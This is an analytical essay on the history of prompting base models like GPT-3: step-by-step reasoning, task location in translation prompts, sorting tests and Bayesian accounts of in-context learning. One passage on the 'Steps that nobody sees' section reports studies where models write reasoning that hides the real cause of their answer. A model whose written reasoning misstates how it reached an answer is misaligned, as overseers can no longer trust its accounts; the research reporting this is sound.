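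Robertson ran the method in two separate GPT-3 sessions, copying the results from one to the other. One session split the first number from the rest of the list, and the other added that number to the total. Near the end, he wrote that the result was 16 and the head of the list was 5, and asked for the sum. GPT-3 replied, "The result is 16 plus 5 which is 21." That was the correct total for the whole list, although he had twice regenerated a reply that wasn't an answer.

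GPT-3 did worse with larger numbers. For 455 plus 38, after a reminder about carrying, it answered 483 and added, "I remembered to carry this time!" Robertson explained that 8 plus 5 is 13, so the answer should be 493. The transcript then has two correct sums that need carrying, 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76. But for 115 plus 23, which needs no carrying, GPT-3 wrote that it had to carry the 1 and answered 1241 instead of 138. Robertson concluded that it "almost learned to carry and then over-fit", meaning that it applied the pattern of the last few examples to a sum that didn't need it.

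Robertson did a large share of the work. He settled on taking one item at a time, remembered the list and the total, decided when to stop and corrected the mistakes. GPT-3 only split short lists and added small numbers. One commenter warned that people would favour demonstrations in which the human's contribution was hardest to see, but thought there was only a little of that here. That seems generous, since a few lines of ordinary code could replace everything GPT-3 did in the final run. The dialogue better supports a narrower claim, that GPT-3 could do a long task in pieces when each piece was easy and someone else kept track of them.

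Another commenter pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon as a custom prompt, with Dragon switched on, and got the useless suggestion to call a function named "recursive_sum()". As Walton explained that August, GPT-2 wrote the first continuation of a custom prompt, so the commenter was probably testing GPT-2. The muddled first reply Robertson got may also have come from GPT-2.

### Why written steps help

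GPT-3 produces each token with one pass through its 96 layers, whether the token ends a common phrase or a long calculation. If it has to answer 455 plus 38 without writing out steps, it must add the units, carry the 1 and finish the other columns within that pass.

If GPT-3 writes the working first, it can begin with 5 plus 8 is 13, write 3 and carry 1. The carried 1 is then in the text, so the next pass only needs to add 5, 3 and 1. Each token requires at most a sum that GPT-3 has memorised.

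Writing a result down also lets every layer of the model use it. When GPT-3 processes a later token, each layer can draw on what the layer below computed for earlier tokens, so a result that first appears in layer 90 is available only to the six layers above it. Once GPT-3 has written the result as a token, that token enters at the first layer, and all 96 layers can use it.

If $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $r$ one possible set of written steps, the chance that a model which writes steps first ends with $a$ is

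$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

A good prompt makes useful steps more likely, which makes the right answer more likely. Wrong steps make it less likely, as in the sum that came to 1241. If a calculation takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins it, the answer will be right only about 60% of the time. Splitting up a problem therefore helps only when the steps are much easier than the whole.

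The blog post *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* shows how one written reasoning step can change the probabilities of GPT-3's answers. The prompt asked whether various products were good to sell to startups. For a suite of legal compliance tools, davinci gave "Yes" a probability of 53% and "No" 42%. The post then added a line of reasoning to each solved example and let GPT-3 write one for the legal tools. GPT-3 wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, and the probability of "No" rose to 88%.

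The prompt had given GPT-3 a strong hint, though. One of its examples said that startups are usually too small to have an in-house legal team, and GPT-3 more or less repeated this. It was also only the blogger's opinion that "No" was the right answer. Still, the test shows that having GPT-3 write a reason before its verdict can reverse the verdict.

### When the answer comes first

If the first token of a reply is "No", the explanation that follows cannot change it. The explanation continues a text that already contains a verdict, and people usually defend a verdict they have just stated.

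Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, call this rationalization, a term they take from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. They suspected it was one reason GPT-3 scored barely above chance on parts of a large multiple-choice exam. The format required a letter as the first token, which left no room to work through the problem first, as a person would on scratch paper. To fix this, they delayed the answer with a line such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices".

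### Step-by-step prompting without a human

Robertson and KaryoKleptid had guided GPT-3 by hand. Reynolds and McDonell, who credit both of them, pointed out in February 2021 that nobody could run a large test that way. They thought GPT-3 already knew many procedures for solving problems, so a prompt might only need to invoke one.

"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models: Beyond the Few-Shot Paradigm" used the term metaprompt for a general prompt, wrapped around a question, that leads the model to write a specific procedure for answering it. Some metaprompts were a few words long, such as "This problem asks us to" or "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." Others were templates with blanks for GPT-3 to fill, including one that had it name an expert to answer the question.

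A program that scores GPT-3's answers has to find them, and GPT-3 might keep writing without ever stating one. Reynolds and McDonell therefore inserted the words "Thus, the correct answer is" and let GPT-3 complete the sentence. To decide when to insert them, their software calculated, after every generated token, the probability GPT-3 assigned to those words coming next. That probability should be low while the reasoning is unfinished. The software inserted the phrase where the probability was highest.

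This use of log probabilities is ingenious but expensive. If the prompt has 200 tokens and the reasoning has 100, checking after every token takes 100 extra requests. Each request contains the whole text so far, so together they use about 25,000 tokens. At davinci's public price of 6 cents per thousand tokens, a single question would have cost around $1.50.

GPT-3 got the paper's arithmetic example wrong. The problem was to find f(f(3)), given f(x) = x*x. Since f(3) is 9, the answer is f(9), or 81. After the line about splitting the problem into steps, GPT-3 at temperature zero wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27. It added that f(3) = 9, "so f(f(3)) = 27."

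The second line contains the step that GPT-3 needed, but by then it had already written 27, and it kept that answer. The prompt was meant to elicit steps, but GPT-3 gave a hasty answer and then justified it, the same failure that Reynolds and McDonell describe on the previous page. They print the example without mentioning that it is wrong. Another of their wrappers, "To solve this problem,", also led GPT-3 to 27, through the plausible but false claim that f(f(x)) is x cubed. One of the two later admitted having thought that reasoning was correct until a reader pointed out the mistake, months after publication.

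The line about splitting the problem into steps also failed on a verbal question, which asked for the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The correct answer is "fledgling" and "experience", because a fledgling lacks experience just as a braggart lacks modesty. GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan and correctly noted that a braggart is the opposite of modest. But when it carried out the plan, it only noted that both words in each option were nouns, without working out how they were related. It eliminated the right answer and chose "invalid" and "malady". The wrapper "To solve this problem," did lead GPT-3 to "fledgling", which was the first option on the list.

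Reynolds and McDonell presented the paper as exploratory and gave no success rates for these prompts. A reader could not tell from their examples alone whether asking for steps helped GPT-3.

### Scratchpads and chains of thought

Researchers at Google and elsewhere measured the effect over the next 15 months. *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) tested language models that wrote intermediate results into a "scratchpad". One task was to evaluate a polynomial, which is similar to the f(f(3)) problem but longer. With a few solved examples in the prompt, accuracy was 8.8% when the model had to answer directly and 20.1% when the examples included the working. After fine-tuning, the figures were 31.8% and 50.7%. None of these models had been trained to follow instructions.

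Wei and colleagues gave the method its lasting name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022). Their prompts for maths problems contained eight solved examples, each with a few sentences of reasoning before the answer. Adding this reasoning raised the score of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The GPT-3 model they tested, text-davinci-002, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, but it had instruction training. Models below about 10 billion parameters did no better or did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. GPT-J was below that size, so its users would have had little chance of discovering the technique.

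Wei and colleagues also tested the two explanations given above, using LaMDA, another Google model without instruction training. It solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with ordinary examples and 14.3% with reasoning before the answer. When the same reasoning came after the answer, it did not help, and the model solved 6.1%. They also had the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra passes but no useful text to work from. It solved 6.4%, so the benefit depended on what the steps contained and not just on the additional computation.

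Kojima and colleagues (May 2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. When the model had written its reasoning, a second prompt appended the words "Therefore, the answer is" and collected the result. This is Reynolds and McDonell's procedure without the probability calculation. Kojima and colleagues compared several phrases on MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that each take more than one step, using text-davinci-002:

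| Phrase after the question | Correct |
|---|---|
| No phrase | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

Reynolds and McDonell's phrase about splitting the problem into steps, which Kojima and colleagues credit to them, raised accuracy by 54.5 percentage points over the bare question. "Let's think step by step" did 6.5 points better, a difference of 39 problems. Some of that difference may be luck, because Kojima and colleagues chose the best phrase using the same questions they scored it on.

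The 2021 phrase did so badly in the 2021 paper largely because of the model. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original davinci, the engine that Reynolds and McDonell had used. "Let's think step by step" raised its score on MultiArith from 3.3% to only 19.7%, while solved examples with written reasoning raised it to 44.3%. The original GPT-3 could therefore use steps fairly well when it had a pattern to copy, but a single sentence was a weak way of asking for them. Instruction training probably accounts for much of the later improvement, though text-davinci-002 also differed from the original in other ways, including more training on computer code.

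Sprague and colleagues (2024) later narrowed the claim, concluding in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that written reasoning helps mainly with maths and symbolic logic. The AI Dungeon players had first tried it on this kind of problem.

### Who noticed and who measured

In an April 2026 article for The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*, Alex Reisner argues that the industry is just copying a trick those gamers invented in 2020. Some reposts of the 4chan screenshots date them to 2022, which would be after the first academic papers, but both the article and Branwen's directory give 2020.

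The players have a good claim to being the first to notice that a prompt could make GPT-3 reason in steps. KaryoKleptid's tweets are the earliest examples with an exact date. Branwen lists the 4chan posts as older but gives only the year, and anonymous screenshots are hard to check. Several other people found much the same thing in 2020. A user called blixt had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, and Robertson called his own idea unoriginal.

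Researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before GPT-3. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, which Ling and colleagues published in 2017, describes models that solve algebra problems and explain their solutions. The discovery in 2020 was that a model without such training would also write out its reasoning if the prompt called for it.

A screenshot of a correct sum doesn't show whether the method is reliable or the dialogue was lucky. In 2020, Matt Brockman reported 69% on the development questions of WiC after having GPT-3 clarify the words first. Brown and colleagues had got no better than chance on WiC. But it took the papers by Nye, Wei and Kojima to establish how large the effect was, which tasks it appeared on, and that it was absent in small models.

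The word "copying" is therefore partly fair. The idea has a documented path from KaryoKleptid and Robertson to Reynolds and McDonell, who cite them, and then to Kojima and colleagues. Other researchers could easily have had the same idea independently, since maths teachers tell pupils to show their working. "Copying" fits the models of 2026 less well, because their developers no longer rely on a prompt to get the steps.

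### Steps that nobody sees

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, one trained to write a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek published a recipe for such a model in January 2025. The recipe started with a strong base model and gave that model problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions and programming tasks. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kind of text that had led to correct answers. Nobody had to write the steps or grade each one. By May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

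The written steps don't always show how a model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models solved examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always (A). On new questions, the models tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning in its favour that never mentioned the pattern. The reasoning came before the answer, as Reynolds and McDonell had advised, but it was still a rationalization of an answer that the prompt had already made likely. In another study, co-authored by Weiyan Shi, researchers removed half of the reasoning that models had written for maths questions, and the scores barely fell.

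Models can also do more now without writing out their steps. Each token still gets one pass through a fixed number of layers, as in the 2020 explanation, but a stronger model can fit more of a problem into that pass. A 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Branwen's directory, estimates that frontier models without written reasoning solve about half of the problems that take three minutes. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that, with special training, a model can use a row of dots to solve problems it otherwise couldn't, though LaMDA had failed to use dots this way.

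## The French-to-English test and the claim that examples locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell gave no success rates for their step-by-step prompts, but they reported numbers for one experiment, which measured how well two of OpenAI's smaller engines, babbage and curie, translated French into English with different prompts. On curie, a prompt with no solved examples beat a prompt with ten examples in the GPT-3 paper's format. They concluded that examples often help GPT-3 identify which of its already learned tasks the text calls for, rather than teaching it a new one. They called this task location.

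### The prompts

Brown and colleagues had used two formats for translating French sentences into English. For an invented sentence such as "Le ministre a dit que les négociations reprendraient lundi", the format without examples would be "Q: What is the English translation of", then the sentence, then "A:". The format with examples dropped the question. Ititerated through French sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its English translation, and ended with the sentence to be translated and an equals sign.

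Reynolds and McDonell wrote two new prompts. The "simple colon" prompt puts the label "French:" and the sentence on one line and the label "English:" on the next. They added examples by putting French sentences and their English translations above it in the same layout. The "master translator" prompt introduces a French phrase and then continues like a story: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Neither prompt includes a request to translate. The first looks like an entry in a phrase book, and the translator's words are the obvious continuation of the second.

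### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the runs of one, two, three and four words that they share. If $p_n$ is the share of the machine's $n$-word runs that also appear in the human version, $c$ is the length of the machine's text and $r$ the length of the human's, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

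The middle factor lowers the score of a translation that is too short, because a program could otherwise score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct.

Suppose the human translation is "The minister said that the talks would resume on Monday" and the machine leaves out "that". All 9 of its words match, as do 7 of its 8 word pairs, 5 of its 7 triples and 3 of its 6 runs of four. The translation scores about 67, although nothing is wrong with it. "According to the minister, negotiations will restart on Monday" is also correct, but it shares no run of four words with the human version and would score zero on its own. For this reason, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score, and even very good systems stay far below 100.

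A continuation in French, or a row of blanks, gets a BLEU score near zero. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a model translated every sentence poorly or translated half of them well and didn't attempt the rest.

### The scores

The test sentences came from WMT'14, a standard set of French texts with English translations. The first three rows below give scores OpenAI had published for its models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which Reynolds and McDonell took to be babbage and curie. They measured the other scores themselves through the API.

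| Prompt | Examples | Babbage (or 6.7 billion) | Curie (or 13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format, published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Original format, published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Original format, published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Original format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
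| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On curie, the colon prompt, which replaced the question with two labels, raised the score from 18.7 to 33.3 without any examples. This was 5.4 points higher than the original format scored with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1.

### Ten examples cannot teach French

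Ten sentences contain perhaps a couple of hundred different French words, and most new sentences will include some that aren't among them. The examples also cover only a little French grammar. A model that translates a new sentence correctly must have learned nearly all of its French in training.

GPT-3 had plenty of French to learn from. This time OpenAI had not filtered other languages out of the training text, and they made up 7% of the words. *MT Weekly GPT 3* (2020), a blog post on machine translation, put their total at 21 billion words. By comparison, Brown and colleagues noted that their 64 sentence pairs came to a page or two of text.

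If the model's French comes from training, the examples must help in some other way, probably by making it clear that a translation should come next. On curie, the two labels did this just as well. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the GPT-3 paper had significantly underestimated what the model could do without examples. They also wrote that small format changes improved most of that paper's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for answering questions, but they gave no figures.

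In May 2020, the blogger Nostalgebraist had already guessed that OpenAI's researchers were dividing a task into "knowing how to do it" and "knowing we are doing it right now", with training supplying the first and the examples the second. Nostalgebraist wrote of examples that "locate the task", but thought arithmetic was a bad way to test the idea. About nine months later, Reynolds and McDonell tested it more directly by removing the examples and checking whether the score fell.

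### Why one example made things worse

Adding one example to the colon prompt lowered its score by 5.7 points on curie and 5.5 on babbage. If the model learned the task from examples, one example should have raised the score at least slightly.

When Reynolds and McDonell read the output, they found that GPT-3 was treating the example's meaning as relevant to the new sentence, as if the two came from one continuous story. They called this contamination. Suppose the example is the sentence about the minister's talks and the next French sentence is "Elles ont échoué", which means "They failed". A reader who takes the two as one story will assume that "they" are the talks, and might translate it as "The talks failed." That would be sensible in a news report, but it's wrong if the sentences have nothing to do with each other. (This example is invented, since the paper prints none of the contaminated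 translations.)

With ten pairs on unrelated subjects, the story reading becomes much less plausible. The text looks like a list, whose items needn't be related. This would explain why the colon prompt's score fell with one example and recovered with ten.

In the original format, one example raised curie's score from 18.7 to 24.1. This doesn't contradict the explanation, because the wording changed as well. The prompt without examples was a question that often failed to produce any translation, so switching to equals signs could easily have raised the score more than contamination lowered it.

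Reynolds and McDonell suggested embedding the examples in text that makes clear they are separate cases. They also pointed out that contamination can be useful. Other researchers had improved GPT-3's results by matching the examples' content to each question.

### A prompt should rule out the wrong continuations

The paper also gives a general rule for writing prompts. A prompt should both fit the continuation the user wants and be "inconsistent with undesired continuations".

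The rule follows from how a base model works. A person who reads an ambiguous note settles on one interpretation, while GPT-3 spreads probability over all the ways anyone might have continued the text, including ways the user never thought of.

Reynolds and McDonell illustrate this with a prompt that begins "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The request is very clear to a person, but GPT-3 often continued with another French sentence, because the passage might well have been longer than one sentence. Starting a new line after the French makes English more likely, but passages can run over several lines. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps further, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, although a French passage can itself contain quotations.

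The label "English:" is more reliable than any of these because French text is very unlikely to follow it. Reynolds and McDonell explained the success of long few-shot prompts in the same way. After dozens of solved pairs, almost the only plausible continuation is another solved pair, while after one or two the text could still continue as something else.

Branwen gave similar advice, telling users to imagine the document in which the text they wanted would appear. But a prompt can resemble the right document and still allow several continuations, so the rule adds a useful check by requiring the user to look for them.

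### Weak points in the numbers

The colon prompt outscored ten examples in the original format only on curie. On babbage, it scored 23.5, while the ten examples scored 25.1. The paper's text says that the colon prompt did better, without mentioning this exception. The translator prompt beat the ten examples on both engines, but by only 1.4 points on babbage, and the paper gives no margins of error. Reynolds and McDonell didn't test a version of the translator prompt without "masterful" and "flawlessly", so it is unclear whether the praise contributed.

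The theory also doesn't easily explain why curie, given ten examples in each layout, scored 33.4 in the colon layout but only 27.9 with equals signs. If ten examples are enough to locate the task, the punctuation between them shouldn't matter this much. Naming the two languages may have helped, or some of the equals-sign prompts may still have produced no translation. Babbage did slightly better with equals signs, so neither difference supports a firm conclusion.

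OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any that Reynolds and McDonell obtained. They couldn't run 64 examples through the API, so they used ten. Their experiment therefore shows only that a good zero-shot prompt matched a fairly short few-shot prompt on curie, not that it matches the best few-shot prompt.

Their reproduction also scored lower than the original. With one example, curie scored 24.1, while OpenAI had published 31.4 for the model they thought curie was. They suggested that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings they didn't know about. One difference is that Brown and colleagues generated translations by beam search. This method keeps several partial translations, four in this case, and extends the most promising ones instead of committing to one token at a time. It usually improves translations and might have raised the colon prompt's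 score too, so its 33.3 and the published 38.3 aren't strictly comparable.

The paper acknowledges that its model sizes were a guess, and they were probably too high. EleutherAI estimated that curie had 6.7 billion parameters, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* quotes an OpenAI page with the same figure. At that size, curie's 33.3 should be compared with 36.4 instead of 38.3, which shrinks the gap from 5 points to about 3. The correction doesn't explain the poor reproduction, though, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model's published score with one example was 31.6, slightly higher than the larger model's.

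### What OpenAI had already conceded

The paper presents task location as a correction to a common reading of the GPT-3 paper, whose title calls language models "few-shot learners". But Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or "simply recognizes and identifies tasks that it has learned during training". They thought the answer might vary by task, and had already concluded that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

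Reynolds and McDonell had therefore chosen a task for which nobody disputed their view of where the knowledge came from. They had the time and money to test only one task, and translation illustrates the idea clearly, but it can't support a general claim about few-shot prompts. The results from the colon prompt don't apply to the difficult cases, which were tasks that Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might learn from scratch, such as unscrambling words or using an invented word after reading its definition.

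The experiment did add evidence that the examples were largely unnecessary. A model might know French and still need several demonstrations before it translates, but on curie two labels were enough.

OpenAI's own results for Romanian point the same way. Without examples, its 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 3.2 from Romanian into English. With one example it scored 26.3. No one could learn Romanian from a single sentence, so the model must have known a good deal of it already and failed to use it when asked the question. The zero-shot scores also rose and fell strangely with size: 16.3 for the model with 2.7 billion parameters but only 8.3 for the one with 6.7 billion. It's unlikely that the larger model knew half as much Romanian. It probably just attempted fewer translations. (As with French, the wording changed when the example was added, so the example may not deserve all the credit.)

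The German results are harder to explain. The largest GPT-3 scored 27.2 translating German into English with no examples, 30.4 with one and 40.6 with 64, so most of the gain came after the first example. Sixty-three more sentence pairs can't teach the model German either, but if the examples only showed that a translation was wanted, it's odd that the first one produced so little of the gain.

### A prediction about failures

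Reynolds and McDonell proposed a way to test their claim. They had noticed that when OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of underscores, like a blank for a student to fill in. They called these failures catastrophic because the model hadn't attempted the task at all.

A score is then roughly the product of two quantities,

$$S \approx a \times q$$

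where $a$ is the share of sentences the model tries to translate and $q$ is its score on those. If examples only locate the task, they raise $a$ and leave $q$ alone. If they teach something about translating, $q$ should rise as well. Curie's 18.7 could mean that it attempted everything and translated badly. It could also mean that it translated as well as with the colon prompt, at 33.3, but attempted only about 56% of the sentences. The published averages fit both.

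Reynolds and McDonell predicted that once the complete failures were removed, the scores with no examples and with 64 would be much closer, and perhaps equal. They expected scores with one example to be significantly worse than either, because of contamination. They also recommended that benchmarks report results both with and without complete failures. This is good advice for any test of a base model, because complete failures call for different remedies than other failures. But they didn't count the complete failures in their own translations, which would have been the most informative use of them.

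### What examples add to a translation

Later work on translation supports the main inference. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation*, Garcia, Bansal and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict text in several languages without giving it paired translations. With five good examples in the prompt, the model beat the best system from a 2021 competition in translating English news into Chinese. Five examples are too few to teach this ability, so it must have come from the unpaired text.

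*Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) describes a test in which researchers deliberately damaged the examples. Damaging the original sentences made surprisingly little difference, while damaging the translations could ruin the results. If the model were learning which foreign words correspond to which English ones, both kinds of damage should have made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the examples mainly show what the output should look like.

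Even when a prompt already makes clear that the task is translation, examples can still show the model how formal the English should be or how closely to follow the original. These choices affect the BLEU score, which counts exact matches with one person's wording. Using examples this way goes a little beyond locating the task, and it might explain the German scores.

The 2021 paper recommended examples for tasks with an unusual format, or tasks that are easier to show than to describe. Some readers still took it to mean that prompts without examples are always better, which one of its two authors denied in a later blog post ("Certainly not!"). The post illustrates the use of examples with "Roish", an invented language in which every English word ends in "ro", so that "fun" becomes "funro". GPT-3 couldn't have learned Roish in training, and no label would locate it. The model would have to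 work out the rule from the example, though the rule is simple and the training data surely included similar word games.

Teaching a model a real language takes far more than ten examples, but a prompt can now hold a whole book, which is enough to teach a good part of one. MTOB tests translation between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model receives a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Google's Gemini 1.5 came close to human performance.

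## List sorting, random labels and whether examples teach

GPT-3 had clearly learned French in training, so the translation experiment could not settle whether examples ever teach a model something new. Sorting numbers is a slightly better test, because GPT-3 could not have memorised the answer for a new random list. In 2021 the pseudonymous writer janus gave GPT-3 a prompt that looked like a demonstration of sorting in the programming language Python and contained no solved examples. GPT-3 sorted better with this prompt than with one containing 32 solved examples.

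### A prompt that looked like a Python tutorial

Aivean's October 2021 script, *Evaluate Codex accuracy on random list sorting task*, uses a prompt written like a tutorial. It was written for Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code. The prompt begins with a few sentences about Python's sort function, which puts the smallest integer first and the largest last. It then gives the words "For example:", the list the user wants sorted, and the line "list.sort() =>". Because the user's list takes the place of the tutorial's own example, a sorted list is the obvious continuation.

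Python itself would display nothing at that point, because `list.sort()` rearranges the list without returning a value. The prompt works as an imitation of a tutorial, where an author would show the result.

janus also found that accuracy fell steadily as more examples followed a description of the task, and called this "distraction". On this explanation, GPT-3 inferred the task better from the description than from the examples, and adding examples made it rely more on the weaker clue. Contamination could also have contributed, as it seems to have done in translation, if numbers from earlier lists found their way into the answer.

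The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger later reran the test on davinci's replacement, davinci-002. The new model sorted five-number lists almost perfectly with any prompt, so Roger used lists of ten. With 32 examples and no Python text, it sorted about 25% of the lists correctly. With no examples it sorted about 60%, and adding the Python text made no difference.

Roger tested 200 lists per prompt, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the 60% figures and six on the 25%. The examples therefore did harm performance, but a benefit of less than about ten points from the Python text could have gone undetected. Across a broader range of tasks, including question answering and summarisation, prompts written as code do not consistently outperform plain text on davinci or two of its successors.

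Roger found no clear differences between the prompts with Mixtral 8x7B, a newer base model from the French company Mistral. All the scores were within the margin of error, though more examples may have helped slightly. Roger suggested that models past a certain size may do this kind of problem about as well as they can with any reasonable prompt.

The finding by janus that examples can make sorting worse has therefore held up on a second model, but the Python text may have helped only the original GPT-3. Neither theory of examples predicted the harm. If examples taught sorting, 32 of them should have helped, and if they only identified the task, they should at least have done no harm.

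Roger was also looking for a case where a clever prompt beats fine-tuning on the same number of examples. A prompt that beats 32 examples in the context window doesn't show this, because fine-tuning on those examples might work much better.

### Choosing among possible tasks

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues gave task location a mathematical form. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a Wikipedia biography, that shapes all its sentences. To predict documents well, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. The same ability lets it infer what the examples in a few-shot prompt have in common.

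Their example prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt as a whole is very unlike the training text, because no ordinary biography jumps from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. But biographies often give a nationality after a name, which is enough for GPT-3 to pick up the pattern.

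If $t$ is a possible task and $y$ a possible answer, the model's prediction is an average over tasks, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t P(y \mid t, \text{prompt})\, P(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

(Xie and colleagues use an integral, because they allow a continuous range of concepts.) If the examples $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ are independent once the task is known, Bayes' rule gives the weights:

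$$P(t \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n) \propto P(t) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid t)$$

Suppose a model has three readings of the Einstein prompt. The text might give each person's nationality, any fact about the person, or any fact about the person's origins, such as a city or a religion. Before the first example, these readings have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Each example has a probability of 0.9 under the first reading, 0.3 under the second and 0.4 under the third. Suppose also that "Polish" has a probability of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 under the three readings. All these figures are invented, but they show how the weights move:

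| Examples | Nationality | Any fact | Origins | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.80 |

The probability of "Polish" never rises above 0.8, however many examples the prompt has. Training sets this ceiling, which is how well the model does the task once the task is identified. Examples only move the prediction towards it. A clear label can do the same by changing the starting probabilities. If the heading "Nationalities of famous people" gave the first reading a probability of 0.95, examples would add little. The two labels in the French translation prompt may have worked this way.

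Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong reading, relative to the right one, by a fixed factor. For the "origins" reading, the factor is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Xie and colleagues write the relative likelihood after $n$ examples as $e^{nr}$, where $r$ is the average logarithm of that factor, here −0.81. When $r$ is negative, the wrong reading's relative weight shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

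The difficult part of their proof is handling the unnatural joins between examples, such as the one between "German" and "Mahatma Gandhi". These joins are improbable under every concept, so they add noise. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still become as good as possible if each example carries more information about the concept than is lost at the joins. When concepts are too similar for any number of examples to fully separate them, the error still falls as the examples get longer. The questions in a prompt, not just their pairing with answers, therefore carry information about the task.

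The proof makes two strong assumptions: that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and that the prompt's task is one of the concepts behind the training text. The second assumption excludes new tasks, so the theorem cannot show that GPT-3 never learned one. But it shows that a model could improve with more examples without learning anything new about how to do the task.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text built from hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and this effect depended on the hidden concepts. In some settings a prompt with no examples did better than one with several, as in the sorting test. Larger networks also used examples better than smaller networks that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

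Later work extended the Bayesian account. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an analysis in which the error from not knowing the task is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, for $N$ possible tasks and a prompt of length $\tau$. Going from a thousand possible tasks to a million only doubles $\log N$, so doubling the prompt length keeps the bound the same. This may be why a few dozen examples can be enough for a model trained on an enormous variety of tasks. The survey also describes transformers, the type of network used for GPT-3, that behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of mathematical function absent from their training, which is harder to describe as recognizing a familiar task.

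There is also evidence that large language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose a model gives heads a 60% probability after a series of coin flips. If it then generates more flips itself and predicts again, its new predictions should average 60% over many runs, because the invented flips contain no new evidence. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year showing that language models violate it. The formula above is therefore best treated as an approximation that explains the general direction of the results.

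### Examples with random labels

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, examples with wrong answers should mislead it. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct answers in few-shot prompts with random ones. A glowing film review, for instance, might be labelled "negative".

The experiments used six language models, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to the original davinci, and 26 sets of questions. In some sets the model had to classify a sentence, for example as hate speech or not, and in others it had to choose between several answers. Each prompt had 16 examples, and the random labels came from the same options as the real ones. Because of the cost, davinci and one other model were tested on only six of the 26 sets.

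Correct examples improved scores considerably over no examples. Replacing their labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 16 or more barely helped, whether the labels were correct or random. In ordinary training, by contrast, correct labels are essential and more of them usually help.

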